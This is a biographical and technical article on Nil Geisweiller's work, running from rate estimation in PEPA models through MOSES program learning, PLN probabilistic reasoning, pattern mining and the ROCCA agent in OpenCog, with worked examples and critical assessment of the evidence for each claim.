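# Nil Geisweiller: Career and Work on OpenCog, SingularityNET and Hyperon

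## Education, early research and the projects that followed

Nil Geisweiller is a computer scientist who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and reason across many domains at about human level or beyond. Much of that work has been on OpenCog and its largely rewritten successor, Hyperon, two open-source software projects that the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel leads. Before that, Geisweiller studied probabilistic models, first of computer systems and then of living cells.

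Only two events in Geisweiller's early career have firm dates. In 2006 they released EMPEPA, a program that fits models to timing data, as they recorded on its website, *EMPEPA* (2006). In 2008 they published a paper on cell signalling with Jane Hillston, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Marco Stenico; the University of Edinburgh's *Bibliography of papers on PEPA* lists it. The rest of the outline comes from a short profile on the website Upcarta, which mentions degrees at Orsay, a doctorate, a postdoctoral position at Edinburgh, work on OpenCog, and a post as founder and head of AI development at a company named Aidyia. The profile has no date or author and reads like a reposted company biography, so it is usable for the broad order of events but weak evidence for finer details. Geisweiller's later work covers MOSES, which evolves small programs to fit data; PLN, which reasons under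 uncertainty; and MeTTa, the programming language of Hyperon.

### Novamente, OpenCog, SingularityNET and Hyperon

Two of these names refer to companies and two to software, and Goertzel is connected to all four. Novamente LLC was an AI consulting and product development firm in Washington, DC. Goertzel was its chief executive, chairman and chief scientist before he moved to Hong Kong in 2011, according to the Rise of AI conference biography *Dr. Benjamin Goertzel*.

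OpenCog is a framework for building AGI that has been open source since 2008. Goertzel has chaired the OpenCog Foundation since that year, according to The Org's company directory entry, *Ben Goertzel*. The Upcarta profile lists Geisweiller as the "third partner", with Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, in developing what it terms a machine learning toolkit. Such a biography is poor evidence for who wrote which part of a large code base.

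SingularityNET is a company with a blockchain-based platform for AI services. Goertzel became its chief executive in June 2017, according to The Org. SingularityNET and TrueAGI, another company that Goertzel leads, do most of the development of Hyperon, the newest of the four, according to CoinDesk's speaker biography *Ben Goertzel*. Since Hyperon's arrival, developers have called the original software OpenCog Classic.

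Both generations of the software store knowledge in an AtomSpace, a shared graph whose nodes and links are both called atoms. A node can stand for a concept such as *falcon*, and a link can stand for a relation such as *a falcon is a bird*. An inference rule is a template for making new atoms from old ones. One of the simplest turns *A is a B* and *B is a C* into *A is a C*.

Suppose the AtomSpace holds three facts: a kestrel is a falcon, a falcon is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies the rule wherever it fits. The first two facts yield *a kestrel is a bird*, the last two yield *a falcon is an animal*, and a second round yields *a kestrel is an animal*, bringing the total from three links to six. With a chain of 100 such facts, the same procedure would end with 5,050 links, nearly all of which nobody had asked for.

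Backward chaining starts from the question. To show that a kestrel is an animal, the program needs a middle term B such that a kestrel is a B and a B is an animal. It tries *bird*, which has a direct link to *animal*, and then only has to show that a kestrel is a bird. It does this with *falcon*, since a kestrel is a falcon and a falcon is a bird. The proof uses the rule twice and never derives that falcons are animals. But a large AtomSpace contains many possible middle terms, most of which lead nowhere, and each one raises further questions. Deciding which steps to try, so that the search stays manageable, is the problem of inference control.

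### Education and an unconfirmed thesis

According to the Upcarta profile, Geisweiller earned bachelor's and master's degrees in mathematics and computer science at Orsay, the university campus southwest of Paris. The profile attributes the doctorate to both Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris and the national aerospace research office in Toulouse, but doesn't include the thesis title or year.

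However, *MM Algorithms to Estimate Parameters in Continuous-time Markov Chains* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues, 2023) cites Geisweiller's *Finding the Most Likely Values inside a PEPA Model According to Partially Observable Executions* as a "PhD thesis, LAAS, 2006". LAAS is a public research laboratory, also in Toulouse, but it is not the aerospace office.

The two accounts may be compatible, because in France a university or school awards the degree while the student often works in a separate laboratory. LAAS may only have hosted Geisweiller, in which case his degree could still be from Paris. The title is harder to reconcile. On the EMPEPA website, Geisweiller lists the same title as one of two "papers about EMPEPA", next to *Fitting General Distributions within PEPA model*, and doesn't mention a thesis. His own list from 2006 deserves more weight on this point than a citation made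 17 years later, so Bacci and colleagues probably mislabelled a paper. No thesis record has turned up, so the doctorate's title, subject, year and awarding institution remain unconfirmed.

Geisweiller's time at Edinburgh is better documented, but its dates are no more certain. The University of Edinburgh's *People working with PEPA* lists Geisweiller as a previous contributor to the project, affiliated with Edinburgh, but gives no job title or years. The 2006 software and 2008 paper suggest roughly when Geisweiller was active there, but EMPEPA could have come from the doctorate, the postdoctoral work or both.

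### PEPA and the problem of unknown rates

Performance Evaluation Process Algebra (PEPA) is a formal language for describing systems made of interacting parts. Hillston defined it in a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. A modeller specifies components, the activities each can perform, and a rate for each activity. Components can act alone or cooperate on a shared activity, such as a request involving a client and a server. The University of Edinburgh's *About Performance Evaluation Process Algebra* lists applications including lifts, mobile telephone networks, robotic work cells and online auctions.

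In such a model, an activity with rate r takes a random, exponentially distributed time that averages 1/r. If a component can do either of two activities, at rates of 2 and 1 per second, it does whichever finishes first. This takes a third of a second on average, and the activity with the higher rate finishes first two times in three. From the full description, a program can generate a continuous-time Markov chain, which lists every state the whole system can be in and the rates of jumping between them. Linear algebra then gives the long-run share of time spent in each state, from which the modeller calculates performance measures such as throughput.

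All of this requires knowing the rates, but often people have only a log of how long things took. EMPEPA takes a PEPA model with unknown rates and a set of observations, and searches for the rates that make those observations most likely.

The program accepts two kinds of observation. The first is a set of durations from start to finish, which Geisweiller calls absorption durations because the chain never leaves the finish state. The second is a partly observed run, which records the start, the visible activities, the stop and the waits between them, but not the state of the system during those waits.

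The simplest case can be solved by hand. Suppose a single step has rate r and three observed durations of 2, 3 and 5 seconds. The probability density of one duration t is r × e^(−rt). Multiplying the three densities gives the likelihood, r³ × e^(−10r), where 10 is the total time. Its logarithm, 3 ln r − 10r, has slope 3/r − 10, which is zero at r = 3/10 per second. The best rate is therefore the number of completed steps divided by the total time they took.

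Now suppose the same three durations each cover two consecutive steps, with rates a and b, and the log contains only the totals. If the modeller knew how each total divided between the steps, the rule above would give both rates. But the likely division depends on the rates, since a slow step probably took more of the time. The density of one total is ab/(b − a) × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt)) when the rates differ, and setting the slope of the combined likelihood to zero no longer gives a formula one can solve directly for a and b.

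Bacci and colleagues classify EMPEPA as an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard method for data with hidden parts. It starts with a guess at the rates and improves it by alternating between two steps. The first step uses the current rates to estimate the hidden quantities. The second treats those estimates as if they were data and computes new rates.

In the example, the first round starts with guessed rates of 0.5 and 1 per second. Under those rates, the first step takes an expected 1.16 of the 2 seconds, 1.86 of the 3 and 3.45 of the 5. That totals 6.47 seconds and leaves 3.53 for the second step. Dividing three completions by each total gives new rates of 0.46 and 0.85, which raise the likelihood from 0.00304 to 0.00325. Further rounds bring both rates towards 0.6, where the likelihood peaks at 0.00347. The single-step model reaches only 0.00134 at its best rate of 0.3.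 Two steps fit better because these durations are closer together than those of one exponential step usually are.

That comparison also explains the title of the other EMPEPA paper, on fitting general distributions. PEPA activities have exponentially distributed durations, but many real durations are far from exponential. Chaining and branching several exponential steps produces a much wider family of shapes, called phase-type distributions. EMPEPA requires a model from this family when the data are plain durations. The modeller chooses how to arrange the steps, and the program finds the rates.

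### What EMPEPA could and could not deliver

Geisweiller describes the program as maximising the likelihood "(locally)". The qualifier is important because EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but it can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Bacci and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because the likelihood surface for models of this kind can have many peaks, and finding the highest is computationally intractable in general. The usual remedy is to start from several different guesses and keep the best result.

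Hidden steps can also leave a question that more computing cannot answer. In the two-step example, swapping a and b leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the durations alone cannot show which step was slower. Bacci and colleagues show a second problem: if a log contains only the order of events, every chain with the same jump probabilities fits it equally well, so a system running at double speed cannot be distinguished from the original. EMPEPA's format for partly observed runs avoids this second problem by including the waiting times.

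EMPEPA remained a small program. Its website went up on 9 June 2006, followed by version 0.9.2 on 25 August and version 0.9.3, which fixed some bugs, on 12 September. It required the GNU Scientific Library, a free collection of numerical routines. The page links to documentation, the two papers and slides from a talk at a "PEPA club", but its feature list contains only the word "TODO". The page gives no benchmark figures, so it is unclear how fast or accurately the program ran on models of realistic size.

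Bacci and colleagues later extended the approach to models in the language of PRISM, a widely used tool for analysing probabilistic systems. In their tests on a network of queues, every run converged within 20 rounds. In a model of COVID-19, they used simulated data to estimate an infection coefficient of 0.136 (true value 0.122) and a recovery coefficient of 0.128 (true value 0.127). These results are for a newer algorithm and don't show how well EMPEPA performed, but they do suggest that Geisweiller had picked a real gap. As late as 2023, Bacci and colleagues knew of no built-in support for estimating rates from partial observations in either PRISM or Storm, its main counterpart. In their survey of earlier attempts, EMPEPA, which returned single best values, comes before ProPPA, a language from Hillston's circle that lets the modeller state prior beliefs about a rate and returns a whole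 distribution over its possible values.

### Signalling pathways

By this time Hillston and others were applying PEPA to biology. A signalling pathway is a chain of reactions that carries a message through a cell, and its parts interact at random times, much like clients and servers. Calder, Gilmore and Hillston used PEPA to examine how the protein RKIP affects the well-studied ERK pathway in *Modelling the influence of RKIP on the ERK signalling pathway* (2006).

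A continuous model of such a system describes each concentration as a smooth curve that obeys differential equations, while a discrete model divides each concentration into levels and lets the system jump between them at random. Ciocchetta, Degasperi and colleagues, who worked with Bio-PEPA, a later version of the language for biochemistry, say that the size of the concentration step controls how fine the discrete model is. The two kinds of model may give different results for the same pathway.

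Geisweiller, Hillston and Stenico examined the relation between the continuous and discrete interpretations of PEPA models in *Relating continuous and discrete PEPA models of signalling pathways*, published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2008. Stenico had written a master's thesis on the same two interpretations at the University of Trento two years earlier.

In the continuous model, exactly half of a protein that decays at a constant rate remains after one half-life. In a discrete model that starts at the top of N levels, half remains on average, but individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N) of the starting amount. With 4 levels the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, so a single run is nearly useless for predicting the curve. With 100 levels it is 5 points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. Decay is the easiest case because the average matches the curve at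 every N. When two molecules have to meet before they react, a coarse discrete model can differ from the equations even on average, and the modeller has to show that the difference disappears as the levels get finer.

The Edinburgh bibliography, which runs to 2009, has the 2008 article as Geisweiller's only entry and omits both EMPEPA papers.

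## Joining Novamente and OpenCog: learning programs from data

Geisweiller's earliest dated link to Goertzel is a March 2008 conference paper. *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents, Applied to Virtual Animals* (Goertzel, Pennachin et al., 2008) presented a way to teach computer-controlled animals in Second Life, an online virtual world. Geisweiller is the third of its eight authors. Goertzel's call for papers set a deadline of 30 September 2007, so Geisweiller had probably joined the work by then.

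Geisweiller most likely moved to Novamente between autumn 2006 and autumn 2007, and no later than March 2008. The last EMPEPA release came out in September 2006, but he may have still been fixing bugs in it after changing jobs. Co-authorship doesn't prove employment either. A conference volume from Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) lists his affiliation as Novamente LLC, but that is more than four years later.

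Geisweiller started working on OpenCog between 2008 and March 2009. The project began in 2008, when Novamente released the source code of its AI system, according to LittleSis' *OpenCog Foundation*. On 10 March 2009, Geisweiller announced on the developers' mailing list that the move of MOSES, the program-learning system, into OpenCog was finished (*MOSES integrated*, 2009). The MOSES code came from the software that ran the virtual animals.

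### Teaching virtual dogs

A press article from March 2008, which a blog later reposted as *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), describes a lesson for a virtual dog. The teacher types "I am going to teach you to sit" and makes their own character sit down. The dog watches and copies some of what it sees. At first the program cannot distinguish which parts of the demonstration matter, so the dog may lie down instead. The teacher answers with "good dog" or "bad dog", and the program adjusts its next attempt to make praise more likely.

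Goertzel and colleagues called this imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning. The program estimates how good a candidate behaviour is by comparing it with the demonstrations, without further input from the teacher. The teacher then provides the actual score through praise and blame, and can also correct the animal while it is acting.

Imitation is much easier for a dog in a virtual world than for a robot, because the software gives the dog the coordinates of every object, so it doesn't have to find a pair of legs in a camera image. Goertzel's program mapped the teacher's leg movements onto the dog's differently shaped legs, and the dog tried variations until one earned praise. The dog also recorded its own wanderings and searched the record for actions that tended to come before food or other rewards. In this way it could learn to touch its bowl when someone entered the room.

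Goertzel said the dogs had learned to fetch, kick a ball, dribble, fake a shot and dance a few steps. Deb Roy, an AI researcher at MIT, liked the ideas but asked what results showed progress over earlier attempts. The article includes no success rates, number of lessons per trick or comparison with another method. The paper's abstract describes a method, a software design and an example application, also without figures. The dogs are therefore evidence that the software could learn some tricks, but not of how reliably it learned them or how much of the work the programmers had done in advance.

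### How MOSES learns a program

The dogs' software could switch between MOSES and hill climbing to search for a behaviour. Hill climbing makes a small change and keeps it if the result improves.

Suppose a dog should fetch when the teacher has thrown a ball (A), unless the teacher has said "stay" (B). The right program is *A and not B*, but MOSES sees only the four rows of examples:

| Ball thrown (A) | Told to stay (B) | Should fetch | Program *A* | Program *not B* | Program *A and not B* |
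|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| **Rows correct** | | | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The search starts from a simple program, here *always fetch*, which gets one row right. MOSES then marks the points where this program can vary, which its developers call knobs. In this example, each input has one knob with three settings: ignore the input, require it, or require its opposite. Changing one knob at a time gives four new programs. *A* and *not B* each get three rows right, while *not A* and *B* each get one.

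MOSES picks a good program as its next starting point, or exemplar. If it picks *A*, turning the other knob gives *A and B*, which gets two rows right, and *A and not B*, which gets all four right. The search finds the answer after scoring seven of the nine possible programs. This skips only two programs, but with 20 inputs the same knobs would allow about 3.5 billion programs, of which only 40 are one turn away from the start.

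Before varying a program, MOSES reduces it to a normal form, a standard way of writing it without redundant parts. *A and not (A and B)* behaves exactly like *A and not B*, so MOSES rewrites the first as the second. Otherwise the search would waste time on programs that look different but do the same thing. Redundancy could also make it seem as if *A* didn't matter in *A and A and not B*, because deleting one *A* changes nothing.

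Turning one knob at a time can fail. Suppose the dog should fetch when exactly one of A and B is true. *Always fetch* now gets two rows right, and so does every program one turn away, so hill climbing finds no improvement. MOSES can instead build a statistical model of which settings occur together in good programs, and use it to choose several at once. But no setting of the two original knobs solves this task, because they can only join conditions with *and*. At best, they produce a program that gets three rows right, such as *A and not B*. MOSES has to take that program as a new exemplar and add knobs around it, including one that can attach *or (B and not A)*.

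Rebuilding the knobs was the main idea of the method's inventor, Moshe Looks. Good statistical search methods already existed, but someone first had to choose a suitable set of adjustable parameters, and programs rarely come with one. In *Competent Program Evolution*, a doctoral dissertation at Washington University in Missouri, Looks (2006) proposed automating that choice. MOSES chooses the parameters separately for each exemplar and searches around it in a subpopulation called a deme. *Info-Evo* (2021), a later proposal for extending the method, describes demes as islands that share one scoring function but start from different exemplars and inputs.

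MOSES also favors short programs, which is sensible but can lead to the wrong one. If the teacher never throws a ball after saying "stay", the last row of the table is missing. *A* then fits every example and is shorter than *A and not B*, so MOSES would choose it and the dog would ignore the command. More computing doesn't solve this, because MOSES needs either the missing example or other knowledge about what "stay" means.

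### What Geisweiller added

Looks also wrote the short conference paper *Meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search* (2007) by himself, and he wrote the original MOSES code. Geisweiller began with a private copy of that code. In the 2009 mailing-list thread, he explained that the virtual-pet software, PetBrain, contained a version of MOSES that had split off from the public one. The main difference was in ComboReduct, the component that puts programs into normal form, which could now handle a more general vocabulary. He described the other changes as "probably a few minors improvements". Goertzel named Looks, Geisweiller and a developer called Predrag as the code's authors.

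Geisweiller had wanted to keep MOSES separate because improvements to a copy extracted from OpenCog would be painful to merge back. Goertzel replied that MOSES had no users or developers outside OpenCog, and that Looks had moved on to another project. People in OpenCog, including Geisweiller, therefore had to maintain MOSES.

Lehman (2009), in *MOSES+RNN update 8/19*, described a student project from that summer that used MOSES to evolve small neural networks to balance two poles. MOSES failed on the hardest version of the task, and reducing the networks to a normal form did not help. Goertzel suspected that the search was failing because it treated each variable separately, the same weakness as in the exactly-one example. Geisweiller replied that hill climbing for continuous values would be ready that week, and that "SA" already worked but had bugs. From the context, SA is simulated annealing,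 a method that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. *A hybrid spatial data mining approach based on fuzzy topological relations* (2017) states that MOSES usually outperforms standard genetic programming, partly because of the normal form, but Lehman's result suggests that the benefit depends on the problem.

Judging by the later code history, Geisweiller was one of two main contributors to this part of OpenCog. In the first hundred entries of Ecosyste.ms' *opencog/opencog issues and pull requests*, the account "ngeiswei" opened 26 proposed changes and "linas" opened 28. The entries list only relative ages, not dates, but one concerns a Mac operating system from 2012. A few of Geisweiller's changes were exercises or readme corrections. The more substantial ones sped up the interpreter that runs the learned programs, repaired the selection of relevant inputs, and added ways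 to keep the population diverse.

Diversity matters because programs with equal scores can make different mistakes. In the fetch example, *A* and *not B* both get three rows right, but *A* fails when the dog should stay and *not B* fails when nobody has thrown a ball. A search that keeps both can reach the answer from either one. Geisweiller added several measures of how much two programs' mistakes differ.

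MOSES was later used in finance and to analyze medical data, according to the readme of OpenCog's *MOSES* (2015), which doesn't name the customers. OpenCog now lists MOSES among its "fossils", components that nobody maintains, but makes an exception for AS-MOSES, a version that works with the AtomSpace.

### *Engineering General Intelligence*

MOSES was only one part of the AGI design that Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller published in two volumes. The bibliography of *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) dates both volumes to 2013 and lists all three men as authors. But the title page of *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (2013) credits Goertzel "with" the other two and the OpenCog team, which suggests that Goertzel was the main author. It doesn't show which passages Geisweiller wrote.

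Much of the design also predates Geisweiller's arrival. In 2008 the OpenCog blog announced an online book about OpenCogPrime, a system that drew heavily on Novamente's work since 2001. The 2013 volumes call their version CogPrime.

Part 1 argues that the way to AGI is a system that learns through a real or virtual body and combines several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. MOSES learns procedures, meaning knowledge of how to act, and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) handle reasoning about facts. The central claim is that when one process gets stuck, another can help it continue, which the volume calls cognitive synergy. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), an outside analysis, gives the example of using PLN when a MOSES search cannot reach a confident answer. This could work for the dog with the missing row. If the AtomSpace already held the fact that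 "stay" overrides other commands, PLN could use it to steer MOSES toward the longer program.

Part 2 specifies the architecture, which includes MOSES, PLN, a system that allocates attention by spreading importance values through the AtomSpace, and a pattern miner that searches the AtomSpace for informative structures. All are meant to work on the same store of knowledge, so that one process can use what another has found.

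The volumes don't establish that synergy is strong enough to produce general intelligence. One plausible objection is that a stuck MOSES search gains nothing by handing its problem to PLN if PLN then gets lost among thousands of possible inferences. A direct test would compare each component alone with the combination on the same tasks, with equal computing time, and measure whether the combination's advantage grows as the tasks become harder and more varied. Goertzel acknowledged how much was still unresolved when he dedicated Part 2 to his grandfather, a scientist who would have been "properly skeptical of the big hypotheses made here".

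Four years later, integration was still incomplete. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes mathematically how the processes could help one another, but acknowledges that OpenCog implemented each in its own way, partly for historical reasons. These differences make the promised exchange between the processes harder to build and test.

### Aidyia

While the volumes were in preparation, Goertzel and others started Aidyia, a company that would apply AI to the stock market. It began in Hong Kong in October 2011 with a small team of computer scientists and finance professionals, according to Preqin's *Aidyia*. The venture capitalist Emanuel Breiter provided seed funding, according to Quartz's *Artificial intelligence is the next big thing for hedge funds*. The system was meant to process large amounts of financial data and text and devise its own trading strategies.

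The claim that Geisweiller was a founder of Aidyia rests on the Upcarta profile. Wan calls Goertzel a co-founder in *Hong Kong start-up to bet millions on hedge fund*, which is consistent with there being others, but Preqin lists no founders. Geisweiller's affiliation in the October 2012 conference volume was still Novamente, so Geisweiller may have worked for both companies. MOSES would have been an obvious tool for the job, but its readme mentions financial systems without naming Aidyia.

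The fund took more than four years to start. Goertzel told Wan that it would begin trading real money in June, but *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund* (Metz, 2016) reported in January 2016 that it had gone live the week before, making all its stock trades without human intervention. Metz still called Goertzel chief scientist, although *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists that post as ending in 2015.

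The only performance figure for Aidyia is a 2 percent gain on the first day, which Goertzel reported and Fanatical Futurist's *No humans required, the fully autonomous AI* (2017) repeated. The amount of money was undisclosed. One day is too short to separate skill from luck. A fund with no skill, whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, would gain at least 2 percent on about one day in 44. Judging the system would take months or years of returns, after costs, compared with those of the wider market. Preqin now describes Aidyia in the past tense and lists no funds under its management, but gives no closing date or reason.

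## Probabilistic reasoning in OpenCog Classic

PLN draws conclusions from uncertain facts, whereas MOSES learns programs from examples. The theory comes from the book *Probabilistic Logic Networks* by Ben Goertzel, Matthew Iklé, I. F. Goertzel and A. Heljakka, which Geisweiller's papers date to 2009. Geisweiller later contributed to the software that applies the theory and to methods for steering it.

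### Truth values and the deduction rule

PLN gives each statement a truth value with two parts. The strength estimates a probability, and the confidence, between 0 and 1, measures how much evidence supports the estimate. If 7 of 10 birds in one survey can fly and 700 of 1,000 in another, both surveys give a strength of 0.7, but the second gives a higher confidence.

In *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*, Geisweiller and Yusuf (2023) turn the two numbers into a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of the true probability is. In their formula, a confidence of c stands for ck/(1 − c) observations, where k is a constant. With k = 100, the survey of 10 birds has a confidence of 0.09 and a wide curve, while the survey of 1,000 has a confidence of 0.91 and a narrow one.

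The deduction rule takes *A is a B* and *B is a C* and estimates the strength of *A is a C*:

sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC)/(1 − sB)

Suppose a wildlife park has 1,000 animals. Half are birds (sB = 0.5), 60 percent of all the animals can fly (sC = 0.6), and 90 percent of the birds can fly (sBC = 0.9). A lakeside enclosure holds 100 of the animals, 80 percent of them birds (sAB = 0.8). What share of the lakeside animals can fly?

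The first term covers the 80 lakeside birds. If 90 percent of them fly, that is 72 fliers. The second term covers the other 20 lakeside animals. The park has 600 fliers, of which 450 are birds, so 150 of its 500 non-birds fly, or 30 percent. At that rate, 6 of the 20 fly. The total is 78 out of 100, so sAC = 0.78.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that lakeside birds are as likely to fly as birds elsewhere in the park, and lakeside non-birds are as likely to fly as other non-birds. But the park may well keep its penguins by the lake, and all 50 of its flightless birds could live there.

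| Lakeside animals | Birds that fly (of 80) | Others that fly (of 20) | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the whole park | 72 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Include every flightless bird, and no other fliers | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All fly | 80 | 20 | 1.00 |

The inputs to the rule are the same in all three rows, so PLN returns 0.78 each time. Even if the park counted every animal, which would make the confidence as high as possible, the answer could still be off by 48 percentage points. A more specific fact, such as the share of lakeside birds that can fly, would help. The rule relies on the same assumption at every step of a long chain of deductions.

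### How the URE applies the rules

The Unified Rule Engine (URE) applies such rules to the AtomSpace. Potapov, Belikov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* that a rule has a pattern to look for, a pattern to add, and a function that calculates the new truth value. For deduction, the URE finds the links from A to B and from B to C, adds one from A to C, and calls the function to calculate its truth value.

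The URE can chain rules backward or forward. When chaining forward, it picks facts and rules at random. It can also run rules from outside PLN, such as those for fuzzy logic, and Geisweiller later used it to search for patterns in data.

OpenCog's developers also wanted the system to improve its own reasoning. Rules are atoms, so the URE can in principle reason about them and create new ones. But the functions that calculate truth values were ordinary program code, which Potapov and colleagues describe as opaque to OpenCog. They rewrote the formulas in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, so that the system could use an error in a conclusion to correct the truth values of the premises. In their test, the program used its mistakes about individual apples to learn what share of apples were green. They acknowledged that PLN could have handled this simple task by counting.

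### Dating Geisweiller's part

Someone other than Geisweiller probably did the first port of PLN to OpenCog. The undated project page *PLN port to the OpenCog Framework* (Hart) names Goertzel as the drafter and a developer called "ferrouswheel" as the person who completed it, with forward chaining still to do. In *AI for Theorem-Proving 2019* (Goertzel, 2019), Goertzel recalls preparing a PLN example of commonsense reasoning with Geisweiller and Eddie Monroe "a few years ago", which suggests Geisweiller was working with PLN by the mid-2010s. The first exact date for Geisweiller's work with PLN is July 2017, when Geisweiller asked a mailing list about combining rules.

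It is unclear how much of the PLN and URE code Geisweiller wrote, or when. OpenCog's repository list from May 2024 shows that both were last changed on 2 April of that year, but it doesn't show who made the changes. The pattern miner has a separate repository, OpenCog's *Miner* (2019), which dates from 15 July 2019. The miner itself may be older, since Geisweiller and Goertzel's paper from that summer links to examples in the main OpenCog repository.

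### Joining PLN with MOSES

Goertzel and others combined the two methods in *Speculative Scientific Inference via Synergetic Combination of Probabilistic Logic and Evolutionary Pattern Recognition* (2015). Potapov and colleagues cite it as an example of cognitive synergy.

Combining MOSES with PLN can suggest hypotheses that go beyond the data MOSES has analyzed. Suppose, as an invented example, that MOSES finds that high activity of one gene predicts long life in a set of flies. If the AtomSpace also records that the gene belongs to a family involved in repairing DNA, PLN can infer, with low confidence, that other genes in the family may matter too. Researchers can then test this hypothesis on new flies. It could easily be wrong, because the first gene may affect lifespan for reasons unrelated to its family.

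Geisweiller's 2018 bibliography lists the study under "Goertzel, B., et al.", which doesn't settle what Geisweiller contributed to it.

### Combining rules that each explain part of the data

Geisweiller's clearest individual contribution to the theory is *Partial Operator Induction with Beta Distributions* (2018), published in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Iklé, Franz and colleagues, 2018). It starts with three rules. The first, that the temperature rises if the sun shines, is often true. The second adds the condition that there is no wind and is nearly always true. The third instead adds the condition that the observer is in a cave and is rarely true.

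Geisweiller proposes that someone in a cave should use every rule that applies and give each a suitable weight, rather than rely only on the most specific rule, which seems best but may rest on very few observations.

The method builds on operator induction, which the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff devised. In theory, operator induction considers every program that can assign probabilities to answers. A program gets more weight if it is short and gave high probabilities to past answers, and the prediction is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities. But the cave rule makes no predictions outside caves. Geisweiller calls such a rule a partial operator.

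A program's score for past answers is a product of probabilities, each at most 1. The product has one factor for each day a rule covers, so a rule that covers one day tends to score higher than a rule that covers 20, simply because it explains less. Geisweiller saw this in preliminary experiments.

In *Universal Operator Induction with partial operators* (2017), Geisweiller asked a mailing list whether anyone had already worked out how to handle partial operators, rules that explain only some of the data. The only person to reply, Eray Özkural, thought there were no obvious answers. A week later Geisweiller settled on a stopgap that assumes each partial rule comes with an extra program that perfectly explains the rest of the data, and penalises the rule according to the estimated length of that program.

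In the 2018 paper, this penalty multiplies a rule's weight by 2^(−v^(1−c)), where v is the length of the unexplained data in bits. The parameter c is a guess at how compressible the data are, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning down to a single bit.

Suppose the temperature rose on 16 of 20 sunny days, and the only public holiday among the 20 was a day when it didn't rise. If we start from a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely, a rule based on all 20 days gives a 77 percent chance of a rise on the next sunny day. A rule for sunny public holidays, based on that single day, gives 33 percent. What should we predict for the next sunny public holiday?

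| Penalty for the 19 unexplained days | Weight of holiday rule relative to broad rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 51,000 to 1 | 33% |
| c = 0.5 | about 2,500 to 1 | 33% |
| c = 0 | about 1 to 10 | 73% |

These weights leave out the length of the rules. Mentioning the holiday makes the narrow rule longer, but the extra condition would have to add more than 11 bits to reverse the result at c = 0.5. So the penalty can prevent one unusual day from outweighing 20, but only if c is small enough. Geisweiller reported that 0.5 was "somewhat satisfactory" in early experiments, without giving the results. He called the method "a very crude heuristic", and the example supports that description.

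The intended use was inference control. To prove that a kestrel is an animal, the URE has to choose a middle term. Past proofs might suggest that *bird* is often useful when the target concerns animals, and that deduction rarely helps with some other kind of target. Each of these hints applies to only some searches. Combining them would give an estimate of the chance that a step leads to a proof, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The URE could then mostly take promising steps and occasionally try one whose estimate is very uncertain. Geisweiller wrote that experiments on this were under way, but the paper reports no gain in speed or in the number of proofs found.

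### Mining surprising patterns

To get such hints, OpenCog must find regularities in its past proofs. This was one motive for the pattern miner that Geisweiller and Goertzel presented in *An Inferential Approach to Mining Surprising Patterns in Hypergraphs*, in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Hammer, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019).

The miner starts with a pattern that matches everything and makes it more specific one step at a time. Suppose the AtomSpace contains three facts: a cat is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and a square is a shape. The user wants patterns with at least two matches. *X is a Y* has three, so the miner keeps it. *A cat is a Y* has only one, so the miner drops it and skips its narrower versions, since making a pattern more specific cannot add matches. Geisweiller and Goertzel wrote these steps as rules for the URE. Mining this way is slower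 than in a dedicated program, but it lets OpenCog combine mining with other reasoning and learn from its own search.

Even so, the miner can return an overwhelming number of patterns, most of them dull, so it ranks them by how surprising they are. If 30 percent of households have a cat and 20 percent have a piano, 6 percent should have both if the two are unrelated, and finding 15 percent with both would be surprising. The miner compares the beta distributions of the expected and observed probabilities, so the amount of data matters. In a survey of 1,000 households the two curves barely overlap, but in a survey of 20 the same percentages mean three households instead of an expected 1.2, which could easily be luck.

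Geisweiller and Goertzel also proposed a broader definition, in which a result is surprising when two lines of reasoning about the same statement disagree. If OpenCog already has a link between pets and a kind of food, then the same link for cats should count as less surprising. They had implemented only the version based on independence. They tried the miner on a few small datasets, including one from the SUMO ontology, a large catalogue of general concepts. They wrote of "tentative validation" but left the results out of the paper, so it is hard to judge whether the patterns the miner ranked highest were useful. Ke, Spronck and colleagues, including Goertzel but not Geisweiller, later published a separate measure for the same kind of data in *Surprisingness* (2021).

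### ROCCA

The Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent (ROCCA) combined these pieces in a program that acts in a simulated world. Its repository, OpenCog (2020), dates from July 2020 and was last changed in April 2023. Geisweiller and Yusuf describe the project as a reboot of earlier attempts, including the virtual dogs. ROCCA can connect to OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and to the video game Minecraft, which the published experiment uses.

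The agent starts outside a locked house full of diamonds. It has to fetch a key, enter the house and take a diamond to get a reward. Geisweiller and Yusuf made this easier by replacing the game's basic controls with actions such as "go to the key" and "go to the house". The agent also receives simple facts, such as whether it is holding the key, so it doesn't have to interpret images.

The agent acts at random for 50 steps and records what happens, then spends a few hours learning. The miner looks for rules of the form "in this situation, this action leads to that result", such as that going to the house while holding the key gets the agent inside. According to OpenCog's readme, the miner does most of the learning in practice.

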